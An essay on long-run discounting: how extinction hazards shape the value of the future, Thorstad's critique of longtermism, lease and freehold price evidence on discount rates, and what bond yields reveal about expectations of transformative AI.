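| Hazard per year | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 10,000 years | Expected future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% forever | 37% | practically none | 100 years |
| 0.1% forever | 90% | 1 in 22,000 | 1,000 years |
| 1% for a century, then 0.01% | 37% | 14% | 3,720 years |
| 0.22% for a century, then 0.01% | 80% | 30% | 8,090 years |
| 1% for a century, then 0.001% | 37% | 33% | 36,700 years |

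In the third row, humanity probably dies out within a century, yet its expected future is 3,720 years, almost four times as long as at Stern's constant hazard. All but about 27 of those years come from the 37 percent of cases in which humanity survives the century. The present hazard therefore matters much less than the hazard that follows it.

The fourth row comes from Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for the research group Rethink Priorities. Muñoz Morán stops counting after 10,000 years, which cuts the expected future to 5,117 years. Even so, a policy that halved the risk for only the next five years would be worth 28.6 years of present welfare.

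Longtermists generally prefer a changing hazard to Stern's fixed one. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, rejects pure time preference and accepts that the risk of extinction has an effect like discounting, but wants a hazard that can vary over time and respond to what people do. In *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, Ord writes the survival chance into the value of the future directly. Leaving out pure time preference, the formula is

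V = ∫ S(t) × n(t) × u(t) dt

where S(t) is the chance that humanity survives to time t, n(t) is the number of people alive then and u(t) is how well their lives are going.

Humanity's past offers some evidence about natural extinction risk. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that people could hardly have survived 2,000 centuries if natural risks were above about 1 in 1,000 per century. That rate is 0.001 percent a year, which implies an expected future of 100,000 years. Greaves and MacAskill cite a similar estimate of at least 87,000 years. If Stern's 0.1 percent a year is right, about 99 percent of the danger comes from people's own technology, for which there is no comparable record.

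Including a risk of extinction also solves a technical problem. With no such risk and no discounting, the sum of future welfare may be infinite, and Koopmans's work suggested that impatience was needed to avoid this. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity With Extinction Discounting*, derive a rule without impatience from axioms about fairness. They imagine a chooser who does not know which person they will be, and who has an equal chance of being each member of any generation, provided that generation comes to exist. This chooser maximises total welfare weighted by the chance of survival, as Stern did. The rule works only if the expected number of people who will ever live is finite, so the chance of survival has to fall fast enough.

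### Thorstad's challenge

Many people who want to spend heavily on preventing extinction also think the risk is high. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six. If every later century were as dangerous, humanity could expect to last only about 550 years. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that a high risk weakens the case for this spending, because it makes the future shorter and therefore less valuable to save.

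Thorstad starts from a model of Ord's in which each century has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of all later centuries is v(1 − r)/r, or four centuries' worth if r is 20 percent. A policy reduces this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. It raises the chance of survival by f × r, and survival is worth v/r, so the policy is worth

f × r × v/r = f × v

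The gain from halving this century's extinction risk doesn't depend on how large the risk is. Halving a 20 percent risk raises the value of the future from 4 to 4.5 centuries, and halving a 2 percent risk raises it from 49 to 49.5. Even removing this century's risk completely adds only one century.

This greatly changes Greaves and MacAskill's comparison of AI safety with bednets. If the risk of extinction stays at 20 percent per century, survival adds five centuries on average, or 50 billion lives. Spending $100 on AI safety then saves 0.05 lives, which is twice as many as spending it on bednets, rather than 4,000 times as many. If the risk is 1 percent a year, the $100 saves about 0.01 lives, fewer than it would if spent on bednets.

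More generous assumptions raise the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 percent per century. If value grows linearly, so that the hundredth century is worth 100 times the first, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half of the present century. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries, though it would be worth about 50,000 if the risk were 0.2 percent per century. If all centuries are equally valuable, a policy that cut the 20 percent risk by a tenth in every century forever would be worth about 0.6 centuries, and one that cut it by nine-tenths forever would be worth 45.

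Thorstad notes that critics of longtermism therefore don't need pure time preference to make their case. An extinction risk of 20 percent per century is about 0.22 percent a year, which makes the future worth about 450 years. That is more than the 200 years implied by the economists' median rate of pure time preference, 0.5 percent, but far too little to support longtermists' astronomical estimates of the future's value.

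### A time of perils

The astronomical case can still hold when present risk is high, if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that any civilisation passes through a "time of perils" after it learns how to destroy itself and before it learns how not to. Thorstad adds such a period to the model, with risk at r for N centuries and then permanently much lower. The table shows the value, in centuries of present welfare, of cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent.

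| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

For the long future to justify heavy spending on preventing extinction now, the dangerous period has to be short and the later risk has to be very low. Someone who faces a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a single weekend has good reason to spend heavily on staying alive. If they faced that risk every day for a year, they would almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

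Thorstad doubts that humanity will reach lasting safety. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power, but neither explains how this would cut the risk by a factor of a hundred or more. Thorstad estimates that uniting the world under one government would multiply a large country's stake in survival by at most twenty. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk at 1 in 10,000 this century. An engineered disease or a hostile superintelligence could probably reach colonists on Mars.

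Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people grow richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, the risk of extinction rises and then falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the worst risks come from new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but each country would rather leave the cost of global safety to others, and longtermists themselves complain that the world spends far too little.

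### AI as a danger that ends

Thorstad acknowledges in a footnote that AI might end the time of perils, but sets the question aside as too complicated for one paper. In the comments on Harris's *Summary* (2023) of the paper, one reader objected that AI is the main reason most believers in a time of perils expect it to end. Another replied that a paper should deal with one subject at a time, and that the idea of a benevolent AI fixing everything forever is unproven. The objection seems right for AI policy. Thorstad shows that the astronomical case needs lasting safety but, without discussing AI, cannot show that AI won't provide it.

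*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum reply to Thorstad, distinguishes between state risks and transition risks. Nuclear war is a state risk, because the danger continues for as long as the weapons exist. The arrival of superintelligence may be a transition risk, which people face only once, or never if superintelligence turns out to be impossible. Treating such a danger as a constant yearly hazard counts a one-time risk again every year. The distinction also affects how fast to act. As the interviewer Andy Fitch put it to Ord, state risks need a quick response, while transition risks need careful management.

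People could also run into new dangers after AI. Muñoz Morán modelled a second dangerous period after several safe centuries, and found that this later period lowered the value of prevention now by a quarter or less. The computer engineer Wei Dai, commenting on Harris's summary, questioned whether a risk of 10 percent per century could last forever. He argued that once people have invented nearly everything possible, they can build defences against every known threat without fearing surprises. The risk would then stay high only if some threat had no affordable defence, and Dai put the chance of that at perhaps 20 percent.

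Even a small chance of lasting safety can dominate the calculation. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the risk falls to 0.01 percent per century after this one, and a 90 percent chance that it stays at 20 percent. Cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent is worth 200 centuries in the first case and a tenth of a century in the second. The average is about 20 centuries, 200 times the value in Thorstad's simple model. This is Weitzman's argument about uncertain discount rates, with the lowest hazard in place of the lowest rate. The forum reply treats a 5 or 10 percent chance of lasting safety as reasonable. The result comes close to the simple model's only if that chance is well below 0.1 percent, and Thorstad's objections are not strong enough to justify putting it that low.

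Assuming a constant hazard also implies surprising confidence about the distant future. *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a comment on Muñoz Morán's work, points out that a hazard of 0.01 percent a year, which sounds very safe, leaves about a 10^−43 chance of surviving another million years. Few people would be that sure of the extinction of a species that had already survived its own most dangerous inventions.

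But the same reasoning can give very unlikely futures most of the weight. Greaves and MacAskill note that even a 0.01 percent chance of humanity filling the Milky Way adds 10^32 expected lives, far more than all the likelier futures combined. The estimate then depends almost entirely on a number nobody knows how to choose. A moderate conclusion is easier to defend. Preventing a one-off catastrophe is probably worth many centuries of present welfare, but the evidence doesn't show whether it is worth twenty centuries or twenty million.

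Lasting safety would also make some bad outcomes permanent. Greaves and MacAskill describe a dictator who uses superintelligence to crush every rival and then hands power to an AI with the same aims. Such a regime might protect itself well from pandemics and wars, and people (or conscious machines) might live under it for as long as civilisation lasts. Extinction discounting would barely reduce the weight given to this harm, because the victims would still exist. A low risk of extinction after AI therefore raises the stakes of a permanent loss of control as well as those of extinction.

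### Whether fear of extinction weakens the motive to prevent it

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, reach a conclusion close to Thorstad's by studying impatience. They ask how a person's own death and the extinction of humanity affect the weight people give to the future. In their model, each year a person dies with probability m, humanity dies out with probability M, and the survivors have children at a rate b. The model includes no other reason for discounting.

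People who care only about themselves multiply next year's welfare by (1 − m)(1 − M), because either their own death (probability m) or human extinction (probability M) would stop them from enjoying it. For people who care equally about their descendants, the factor is (1 − m)(1 + b)(1 − M), where b is the birth rate. If the population is constant, births exactly replace deaths, so (1 − m)(1 + b) equals 1. Only 1 − M remains, because births cannot make up for extinction.

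With a death rate of 1 percent and an extinction hazard of 0.1 percent, selfish people discount at about 1.1 percent a year and people who care about their descendants at 0.1 percent. If both groups learn that the hazard is 1 percent, the selfish rate rises to about 2 percent and the other to about 1 percent. The future then loses almost half its value for selfish people and nine-tenths for those who care about their descendants. Growiec and Prettner also consider the viewpoint of a gene. A child carries only half of each parent's genes, so births offset only part of the individual death rate, and the discount rate from this viewpoint lies between those of the two groups.

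Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who acknowledge a greater risk of extinction become more impatient, and so have less reason to invest in preventing it. They think this may help explain why governments neglect climate change, pandemics and AI. Investing less increases the danger, which makes people even more impatient.

Whether the paradox holds depends on the kind of risk and how prevention changes it. The table compares a permanent hazard with a one-off near-term risk followed by a hazard of 0.01 percent a year. Values are in years of present welfare.

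| Policy | Value if the risk is low | Value if the risk is high |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent hazard (0.1% or 1% a year): cut by 0.05 percentage points | 1,000 | 5 |
| Permanent hazard (0.1% or 1% a year): cut by half | 1,000 | 100 |
| One-off risk (1% or 10%): cut by 1 percentage point | 100 | 100 |
| One-off risk (1% or 10%): remove entirely | 100 | 1,000 |

The paradox applies to a permanent hazard but not to a one-off risk. People who face a permanent 1 percent hazard gain little from a small reduction, because the remaining hazard will probably kill their descendants soon anyway. If people survive a one-off risk, their expected future is 10,000 years whether the risk was 1 percent or 10 percent, so each percentage point they remove is worth 100 years. A larger risk gives them more to remove. Jones's spending estimates for people now alive also rise with the risk.

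A one-off extinction risk does raise the discount rate for other projects. A 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade takes 10 percent off the value of a sea wall that will prevent floods in 2126. Someone who learns of the risk should therefore care slightly less about the sea wall and considerably more about AI safety. Applying the higher rate to safety work too would hide its benefit, just as a fixed catastrophe allowance does.

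Growiec and Prettner allow for this by making an exception for policies that people believe will lower the risk, such as a pause in dangerous AI development and some kinds of safety research. But the exception covers almost all prevention, since hardly anyone would pay for a policy they expected to fail. For AI, the rest of the paradox depends mostly on how confident people are that prevention can work. People who think a catastrophe is likely and that nothing can be done about it have reason to live for the present, and better evidence that safety measures work would change their minds more than a lower discount rate would.

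Other extinction risks reduce the value of AI safety only in proportion to their probability. If removing a 10 percent AI risk would otherwise be worth 1,000 years, an unavoidable 20 percent risk of extinction from a pandemic lowers that to 800. Slow projects lose more. With a hazard of 1 percent a year, an institution that takes fifty years to build has only a 61 percent chance of opening before humanity dies out. If the main danger comes from AI in the next 5 to 20 years, the institution will open too late to help.

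## What property and bond prices reveal about the centuries ahead

Estimating a discount rate for distant centuries from market prices requires an asset that pays out in those centuries. Company shares can pay dividends forever, but a share has a single price for all its future dividends, so nobody can tell how much of it investors pay for the dividends of 2226. Most government bonds mature within 30 years. Flats in England, Wales and Singapore offer better evidence, because some buyers there own their flat forever and others only for a fixed number of years.

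### Leaseholds and freeholds

A freehold is permanent ownership of a property. A leasehold is ownership for a fixed term, often 99, 125 or 999 years when first granted, and the buyer pays nearly all the cost up front. Leaseholders can live in the property, let it, mortgage it or sell the remaining years. When the term ends, the property returns to the freeholder.

Suppose two identical flats stand next to each other. One is freehold and sells for £250,000, while the other has 100 years left on its lease and sells for £220,000. Both buyers get the same home for the next century, so the £30,000 difference is what people pay today for the use of the flat from 2126 onwards.

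If the yearly rent is D, rents grow at a rate g and buyers discount them at a rate r, the freehold is worth D/(r − g). A lease with T years left lacks the rents after year T and is worth

D/(r − g) × (1 − e^(−(r − g)T))

The gap between the two, as a share of the freehold price, is therefore e^(−(r − g)T). In the example the gap is 12 percent, so r − g is 2.1 percent. If r − g were 6 percent, the gap would be only £620.

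### Sale prices in Britain and Singapore

Giglio and colleagues applied this idea to almost 1.4 million sales of flats in England and Wales from 2004 to 2013, and to about 380,000 private home sales in Singapore from 1995 to 2013. Identical flats with different leases rarely sell side by side, so they used a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one feature while holding others constant. For Britain it had roughly this form:

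log(price) = lease effect + effects of the flat's features + effect of the district and month + error

The lease effect is the average price gap between leasehold flats with a given range of years remaining and freehold flats with the same features, sold in the same district and month. The features included size, age, condition, heating, parking and the number of bedrooms and bathrooms.

The last two columns of the table apply the formula above at the midpoint of each band. They use rent growth of 0.7 percent a year after inflation, the highest average that Giglio and colleagues found in Britain, Singapore or the United States.

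| Years left on the lease | Price below freehold | r − g | Discount rate (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 80–99 | 16% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Britain, 100–124 | 10% | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| Britain, 125–149 | 8% | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| Britain, 150–300 | 3% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Britain, over 700 | about 0 | – | – |
| Singapore, 71–85 | 24% | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| Singapore, 96–100 | 11.8% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Singapore, over 800 | about 0 | – | – |

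Giglio and colleagues concluded, in both their earlier working paper and the version published in 2015, that people discount payments more than 100 years away at less than 2.6 percent. A rate of 2.6 percent implies a gap of 15 percent at 100 years, since e^(−(0.026 − 0.007) × 100) is 0.15. But 15 percent is the top of the range they reported for 100-year leases. The bottom of the range, 10 percent, implies a rate of 3.0 percent. So 2.6 percent is better read as a central estimate than as an upper limit.

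At a constant discount rate of 2.6 percent, 15 percent of a freehold's value comes from rents more than 100 years away, 2.2 percent from rents more than 200 years away, and about one part in 13,000 from rents more than 500 years away. For a £250,000 flat, these shares are worth £37,400, £5,600 and £19.

### High rates now and low rates later

These low rates are hard to reconcile with the average return on housing, which Giglio and colleagues estimated at 8 percent or more after inflation. To be cautious, they used 6.5 percent. If buyers discounted all rents at that rate, a 100-year lease would sell for only 0.3 percent less than a freehold, a small fraction of the gap the study found.

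Their explanation is that buyers discount the rents of the next few decades at high rates and later rents at low ones. They fitted a curve with this discount factor:

R(t) = e^(−0.0142t) / (1 + 0.12t)

The table compares it with a constant rate of 2.6 percent.

| Delay | Rate for the next year alone | Constant rate with the same effect | $1 million on the falling curve | $1 million at 2.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
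| 10 years | 6.9% | 9.3% | $394,000 | $774,000 |
| 50 years | 3.1% | 5.3% | $70,000 | $277,000 |
| 100 years | 2.3% | 4.0% | $18,600 | $77,000 |
| 200 years | 1.9% | 3.0% | $2,300 | $5,900 |
| 500 years | 1.6% | 2.2% | $13.50 | $2.67 |

With rents growing at 0.7 percent, both sets of rates imply almost the same gap for a 100-year lease, 14 or 15 percent, but the values they imply for a single payment a century away differ by a factor of four. The falling curve is more believable because it also explains much more of the high return on housing. An analyst who accepts it should discount a benefit in 2126 at 4 percent a year. The 2.6 percent figure is much closer to the rate for one more year of delay after the first century.

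Weitzman's argument about uncertain rates could explain such a curve. Another possible explanation is that rents recover after a bad decade, which would make distant rents safer than near ones. When Giglio and colleagues wrote, the leading asset-pricing models predicted flat or rising rates, so the finding posed a problem for financial theory as well as for climate policy.

Later research has mostly supported the finding that discount rates fall as the horizon lengthens. In *Climate Change and Long-Run Discount Rates*, Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues estimated rates for property at many horizons and again found a decline, to 2.6 percent beyond 100 years. In *How Do Households Discount over Centuries?*, Fesselmeyer, Liu and Salvo (2016) also found low, declining rates for private flats in Singapore.

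### Whether time explains the gap

Flats on short leases do not seem to be worse than flats on long ones. Giglio and colleagues compared about 29,000 rental listings in London and found no difference in rents. Tenants don't care how long their landlord's lease lasts, so a difference in rents would have pointed to a difference in quality. Short leases also did not take noticeably longer to sell, and a household survey found that leaseholders and freeholders in similar homes had similar incomes and families. Freeholds and leases of more than 700 years sell at equal prices, which suggests that buyers do not dislike leases as such.

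The most serious challenge came from Silva and Szumilo (2026), who repeated the British analysis in *Rates of discount past* using public records for the same years and places. They found the same basic link between lease length and price, but it disappeared when they controlled for each lease's starting length or compared only flats in the same building. In the original study, controlling for starting length had reduced the price gap for leases of 80 to 99 years only from 16 to 13 percent.

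The starting length matters because two flats with 90 years left may have begun with different leases, one of 99 years and the other of 125. If developers who sold 99-year leases also tended to build in worse spots or to a lower standard, short leases would look cheap for reasons unrelated to time. But these controls may also remove some of the real effect of lease length. Among flats with 125 to 150 years left, only 3 percent had started with more than 150, so few cases can separate the effect of starting length from that of remaining length. Flats in one building also often have similar leases. The failed replication makes the 2.6 percent figure much less secure, but because of these limits it doesn't show that buyers ignore lease length.

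A better test follows the same flat before and after its lease changes. In *Dynamics of the Long Term Housing Yield*, Bäcker-Peral, Hazell and Mian (2025) used more than 130,000 British lease extensions since 2000, most of them for 90 years. They compared the price growth of each extended flat with that of similar flats whose leases did not change over the same period. The extra growth is the value of the added years, all of which lie far in the future. Since the flat is the same, its location and building quality cannot explain the extra growth unless owners who extend their leases also renovate, and the researchers found no sign of this in the listings.

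The result is a long-term housing yield, which equals r − g. It was about 5.2 percent from 2000 to 2006, began to fall with the financial crisis and reached 2.7 percent in 2024. Adding rent growth of 0.7 percent gives a discount rate of about 5.9 percent for 2000 to 2006 and 3.4 percent for 2024. A million dollars a century away is worth $3,200 at the first rate and $35,000 at the second, compared with $77,000 at 2.6 percent. Bäcker-Peral and colleagues warned in a 2024 version of the paper that the level of their yield is not strictly comparable with the earlier estimate, because the leases in the two samples have different lengths. Even so, their lowest yield is well above the 1.9 percent that Giglio and colleagues needed to explain their price gaps.

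The yield on rents about a century away fell by almost half between 2006 and 2024, and this fall is as important as the level. It is hard to believe that British buyers came to care so much more about the twenty-second century in that time. Bäcker-Peral and colleagues (*American Economic Review*, 2026) think the main cause was a worldwide fall in the return on safe assets. They also found that the yield fell more where land for building is scarce and stays higher where long-run climate risk is greater. A government that had set its rate for the distant future from these leases would have had to cut it by about 2.5 percentage points within a generation.

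### The right to extend a lease

The owner of a British lease with 100 years left can often extend it. Since 1993 most owners of leasehold flats have had a legal right to buy 90 more years, and if they cannot agree a price with the freeholder, a tribunal decides. The tribunals use their own discount rate, which a decision known as *Sportelli* has effectively fixed since 2007 at 5 percent for flats and 4.75 percent for houses, according to *Leasehold enfranchisement valuation rates* (2026), a consultation by the British housing ministry (MHCLG) on whether to change it. The rate for houses adds 4.5 percent for risk to a safe return of 2.25 percent and subtracts 2 percent for rising house prices. Because it already subtracts growth, the comparable figure above is 1.9 percent, not 2.6 percent.

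MHCLG gives the example of a £250,000 flat with 100 years left on its lease. At a 5 percent discount rate, the right to the flat after the lease ends is worth £1,901. The owner would pay another £2,675 to be free of ground rent, a small yearly charge, bringing the total to £4,576. The example uses the 990-year extension that a 2024 law will introduce, but at this rate a 90-year extension would cost almost as much. If the flat sells for 10 percent less than a freehold, it sells for £25,000 less. Buyers who knew they could extend the lease for under £5,000 should not need such a large reduction.

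Short leases may sell for less partly because extending them involves lawyers, valuers and 6 to 18 months of bargaining, and many buyers know little about the process. Until recently, buyers also had to own the flat for two years before extending. If the price gap between short and long leases includes compensation for this trouble, distant rents are worth less to buyers than the gap suggests, and their discount rate is higher. Giglio and colleagues stress the opposite effect, that a cheap right to extend makes short leases more valuable and so narrows the gap. Nobody has shown which effect is larger.

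In Singapore, leaseholders have to ask the government for an extension, and it approved only about 60 percent of applications between 2007 and 2010. The gap at 100 years was still close to Britain's. *The Time Value of Housing* (Bracke, Pinchbeck and Wyatt, 2017) avoids the problem by using British leases sold before the 1993 law. It also finds that discount rates fall over longer horizons, to about 3 percent at 100 years after subtracting rent growth, which means 3.7 percent before subtracting it if rents grow at 0.7 percent.

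The legal rate is no more reliable as a measure of how people value the future. When the ministry asked the Government Actuary's Department to update it, Ward (2026), in *Leasehold Reform Deferment rates*, used the same formula to calculate two main rates for houses, keeping the 4.5 percent for risk in both. The first, 1.6 percent, updates the safe return by the tribunal's original method and raises house price growth to 3 percent to allow for a change in how Britain measures inflation. The second, 6.05 percent, takes the safe return from recent yields on 40-year bonds and cuts growth to 0.5 percent. Ward advised against using the lower rate on its own. A £250,000 house that becomes available in 100 years is worth £50,600 today at the lower rate and £700 at the higher one.

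### Bonds and the long history of interest rates

Inflation-linked government bonds have none of these legal complications and are nearly risk-free. Giglio and colleagues found that British ones paid an average of 1.4 percent a year above inflation from 1998 to 2013, with little difference between maturities up to 25 years. If the discount rate on distant rents is 2.6 percent, the risk premium is 1.2 percentage points. But the Bank of England publishes these yields only up to 40 years ahead, so the last 60 years of the comparison are a guess.

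Bond yields have also varied too much to be a reliable guide to long-run discount rates. Ward calculated a five-year average of the real interest rate that British bond prices implied for ten years ahead. It was 2.1 percent in 2003, minus 2.0 percent in March 2022 and 0.1 percent in September 2025. At minus 2 percent, £1 a hundred years from now is worth about £7 today, a valuation few people would accept. Pension funds also buy many of these bonds to cover what they owe, and their demand can push yields down regardless of what anyone thinks about the distant future.

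The real yield that investors expected on British government debt 30 years ahead rose back up by about 3.5 percentage points between 2020 and 2023, while the long-term housing yield stayed low. Bäcker-Peral and colleagues infer that temporary forces, such as tighter monetary policy, raised bond yields. They may be right, but someone choosing a discount rate for 2126 would have got quite different rates from the two markets in the same year.

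A few governments have sold 100-year bonds. Austria did so at a yield of 2.1 percent in 2017 and about 0.9 percent in 2020. Neither bond protects its holders against inflation, and most of their value comes from early payments. At a yield of 2.1 percent, the interest from the first 33 years makes up half of the price and the final repayment only an eighth. Argentina also sold a 100-year bond in 2017, at almost 8 percent, and defaulted three years later. Most of that yield compensated investors for the risk of default and had little to do with how they valued payments in 2117.

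Perpetual bonds pay interest with no end date. Britain's consols were the best-known example until the government paid off the last of them in 2015, as their terms allowed. At a yield of 3 percent, interest due after the first hundred years accounts for 5 percent of a perpetual bond's value, and the share is even smaller for a lender who expects early repayment.

Paul Schmelzing's *Eight centuries of global real interest rates* (2020) found that real rates have fallen by 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points per century since the 1300s. Kenneth Rogoff, Barbara Rossi and Schmelzing, in *Long-Run Trends in Long-Maturity Real Rates* (2024), concluded that long-term rates tend to return to this slowly falling trend after a shock.

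If shocks fade, as Rogoff and his co-authors found, Newell and Pizer's mean-reverting model of American rates is closer to the truth than their random-walk model, and uncertainty alone gives less reason for a steeply falling discount rate. The downward trend is another reason for lower rates later, but it can't continue at that pace forever, because a rate of 2 percent that fell by 1.6 points per century would be negative after 125 years.

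A long record of interest rates also differs from the interest rate on a very long loan. The historical series joins together thousands of loans, most of which lasted years or decades, and none was made in 1400 for repayment in 1900. The record shows how the reward for waiting a few decades has changed, and some of that change probably reflects safer borrowers.

### Buyers who plan to resell

Most leasehold buyers will also sell long before the lease ends, and the price they expect then depends on how many years will be left. At the rates in the constant 2.6 percent example, a 100-year lease on a flat worth £250,000 as a freehold sells for £212,600. Ten years later, with 90 years left, it sells for £204,800 if freehold prices haven't changed. Even a buyer who does not care about anyone alive in 2126 will pay less for the lease than for the freehold because of that £7,800 loss, so the gap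 between the two prices is not direct evidence of concern for later generations.

Property prices can reflect the value of distant rents even when owners plan to resell, because each buyer has a reason to think about what the next one will pay. That link would be suspect if people bought freeholds only because someone else would always buy them. Freeholds should then cost more than 999-year leases, which must eventually end. Giglio and colleagues looked for such a premium and found none, even at the height of the housing boom in London and Singapore.

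However, the people in the chain may not know much about the value of distant rents. When Giglio and colleagues informally asked buyers, valuers and estate agents how much cheaper short leases were, the answers varied widely. Many valuers underestimated the discount and many buyers overestimated it, and valuers worked from 200 sales at most. Some of the gap may also reflect problems that arise long before the lease ends. British lenders often refuse mortgages on leases with fewer than 55 to 70 years left, and extensions become more expensive once a lease has fallen to 80 years. A lease with 100 years left will reach that point in 20 years. These thresholds are much less likely to explain the gap on a 200-year lease, which will not reach them for more than a century.

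Property buyers are discounting a risky income. Giglio and colleagues collected house prices for 20 countries since 1870 and found that real prices fell by as much as 7 percent in the three years after a financial crisis began. House prices and consumption moved together in 19 of the 20 countries. A safe payment in 2126 should therefore have a lower discount rate than rent, and a payment that arrives mainly in disasters might have an even lower one. The rate on rents also reflects any chance buyers see that flooding, war or confiscation will end the payments.

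There is almost no evidence for the centuries after 2200. Singapore has no leases with between 100 and 800 years left, and Britain has hardly any with between 250 and 700. On a £250,000 freehold, the rents after 2526 are worth £19 today at a constant 2.6 percent and about £620 on the falling curve. Nobody could detect that £600 difference between the prices of two flats, because a new kitchen would change the price by more. Any rate for 2526 is therefore an extrapolation from leases that end centuries earlier, even though the choice of curve changes the present value of a benefit 500 years away by a factor of five.

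## What interest rates say about AI growth and AI catastrophe

The danger Jones describes is only 5 to 20 years away, and governments sell inflation-linked bonds that mature well after that, so bond prices can reflect it even though they contain little information about the year 2500. Investors who expect AI to transform the economy or kill everyone before a bond matures should pay less for it. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses this idea to infer from interest rates when investors expect such AI to arrive.

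### Why growth and extinction should both raise real rates

People who expect to be ten times richer in ten years have little reason to save, and people who expect to be dead by then have even less. In either case people lend less, so borrowers have to offer a higher real interest rate.

A person who lends one unit of consumption for a year gives up u′(c₀) in welfare today. Next year they get back 1 + r units, provided that humanity still exists, which has a probability of 1 − h. They are just willing to lend when

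u′(c₀) = (1 + r) × (1 − h) × e^(−ρ) × u′(c₁)

With u′(c) = c^(−η) and small yearly rates, this becomes

r = ρ + h + ηg

This is the Ramsey formula with the extinction hazard as a separate term. The table uses a ρ of 1 percent and an η of 1, as Chow and colleagues do.

| Case | h | g | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| Ordinary growth with some extinction risk | 1% | 2% | 4% |
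| Ordinary growth with high extinction risk | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Fast growth | 0% | 10% | 11% |
| Explosive growth | 0% | 30% | 31% |

Chow and colleagues use growth of 30 percent a year as their benchmark for what "transformative" AI would do if people kept control of it. In the forum post that preceded their paper, they noted that real rates in their data had never gone above 5 percent. The 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022, and Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of minus 2.4 percent in autumn 2021. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors were badly wrong.

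Chow and colleagues tested whether expected growth moves interest rates, using professional forecasts of growth and inflation ten years ahead for 89 countries. They measured real rates in two ways, from inflation-linked bonds and by subtracting forecast inflation from ordinary yields, and adjusted both for the risk of default. When forecasters raised their growth forecast by one percentage point, the real rate rose by 0.53 points on average across versions of the test. If that held for explosive growth, an increase in expected growth from 2 to 30 percent would add about 15 points to real rates.

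That is a long way to extrapolate from forecasts that usually change by a fraction of a percentage point. Growth expectations also explained at most a tenth of the changes in real rates. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) report in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that the June 2026 version of the paper again finds a positive link, while earlier studies using shorter-term rates or other inflation measures found a weak or negative one. For ordinary changes in growth, the evidence seems to support the direction of the effect fairly well, but not its size.

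There is no comparable test for extinction, so Chow and colleagues rely on studies of people who learned something about their own life expectancy. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment became available. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the claim that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they don't show whether millions of savers would react the same way to a danger they have only read about.

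### What a low yield can rule out

The formula treats growth and the hazard as known. In practice, investors would assign some probability p to AI causing either human extinction or explosive growth before a bond matures in T years. If humanity has died out by then, the payment is worth nothing. If consumption has grown by 30 percent a year for twenty years, an extra dollar does people about 1/190 as much good as it does now (with an η of 1), so the payment is worth almost nothing to the investor. Investors will therefore pay about 1 − p times the usual price, which raises the yearly yield by −ln(1 − p)/T.

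| Chance of extinction or explosive growth before the bond matures | Added to a 10-year yield | Added to a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

Low yields are good evidence that investors in 2022 did not think transformative AI was more likely than not within ten years, since that belief would have added about 7 percentage points to a ten-year real yield of 1.6 percent. But they are very weak evidence about a 5 or 10 percent risk of extinction, the range in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, so a government can't infer from them that AI is safe. Such a risk would add less than half a point to a 30-year yield, while British 30-year real yields moved by about 3.5 points between 2020 and 2023.

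Forecasters and investors also seem to disagree. On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 has been above 95 percent since autumn 2023, according to Andrews and Farboodi. If investors believed this and expected explosive growth or extinction to follow soon after, real yields would be far higher than they are. But investors may expect human-level AI to arrive without either.

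### Whether investors would act on what they believe

Bond traders may not think about AI in this way. Many study inflation, government borrowing and central banks, and few have reason to form a view on human extinction. In a Mercatus Center podcast interview recorded in March, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin discussed why interest rates still did not reflect the growth that Silicon Valley expects.

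Chow and colleagues answered in their forum post that anyone who knew better could make at least $1 trillion in the market for US government debt alone. If the yield on a 30-year bond that makes a single payment rises from 2 to 4 percent, its price falls by about 45 percent. An investor who has bet against the bond profits as soon as other investors change their minds, without waiting for AI to arrive.

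This works better for growth than for extinction. Someone who expects extinction in 2035 profits only if other people become frightened well before then. They could instead borrow now and spend the money, but banks lend against future income, and a borrower who turns out to be wrong faces old age in debt. Even a bet on explosive growth pays most when the winner is about to become rich anyway. A few well-informed investors might therefore leave a mistaken price in place for years, especially if correcting it meant holding a losing position in the meantime.

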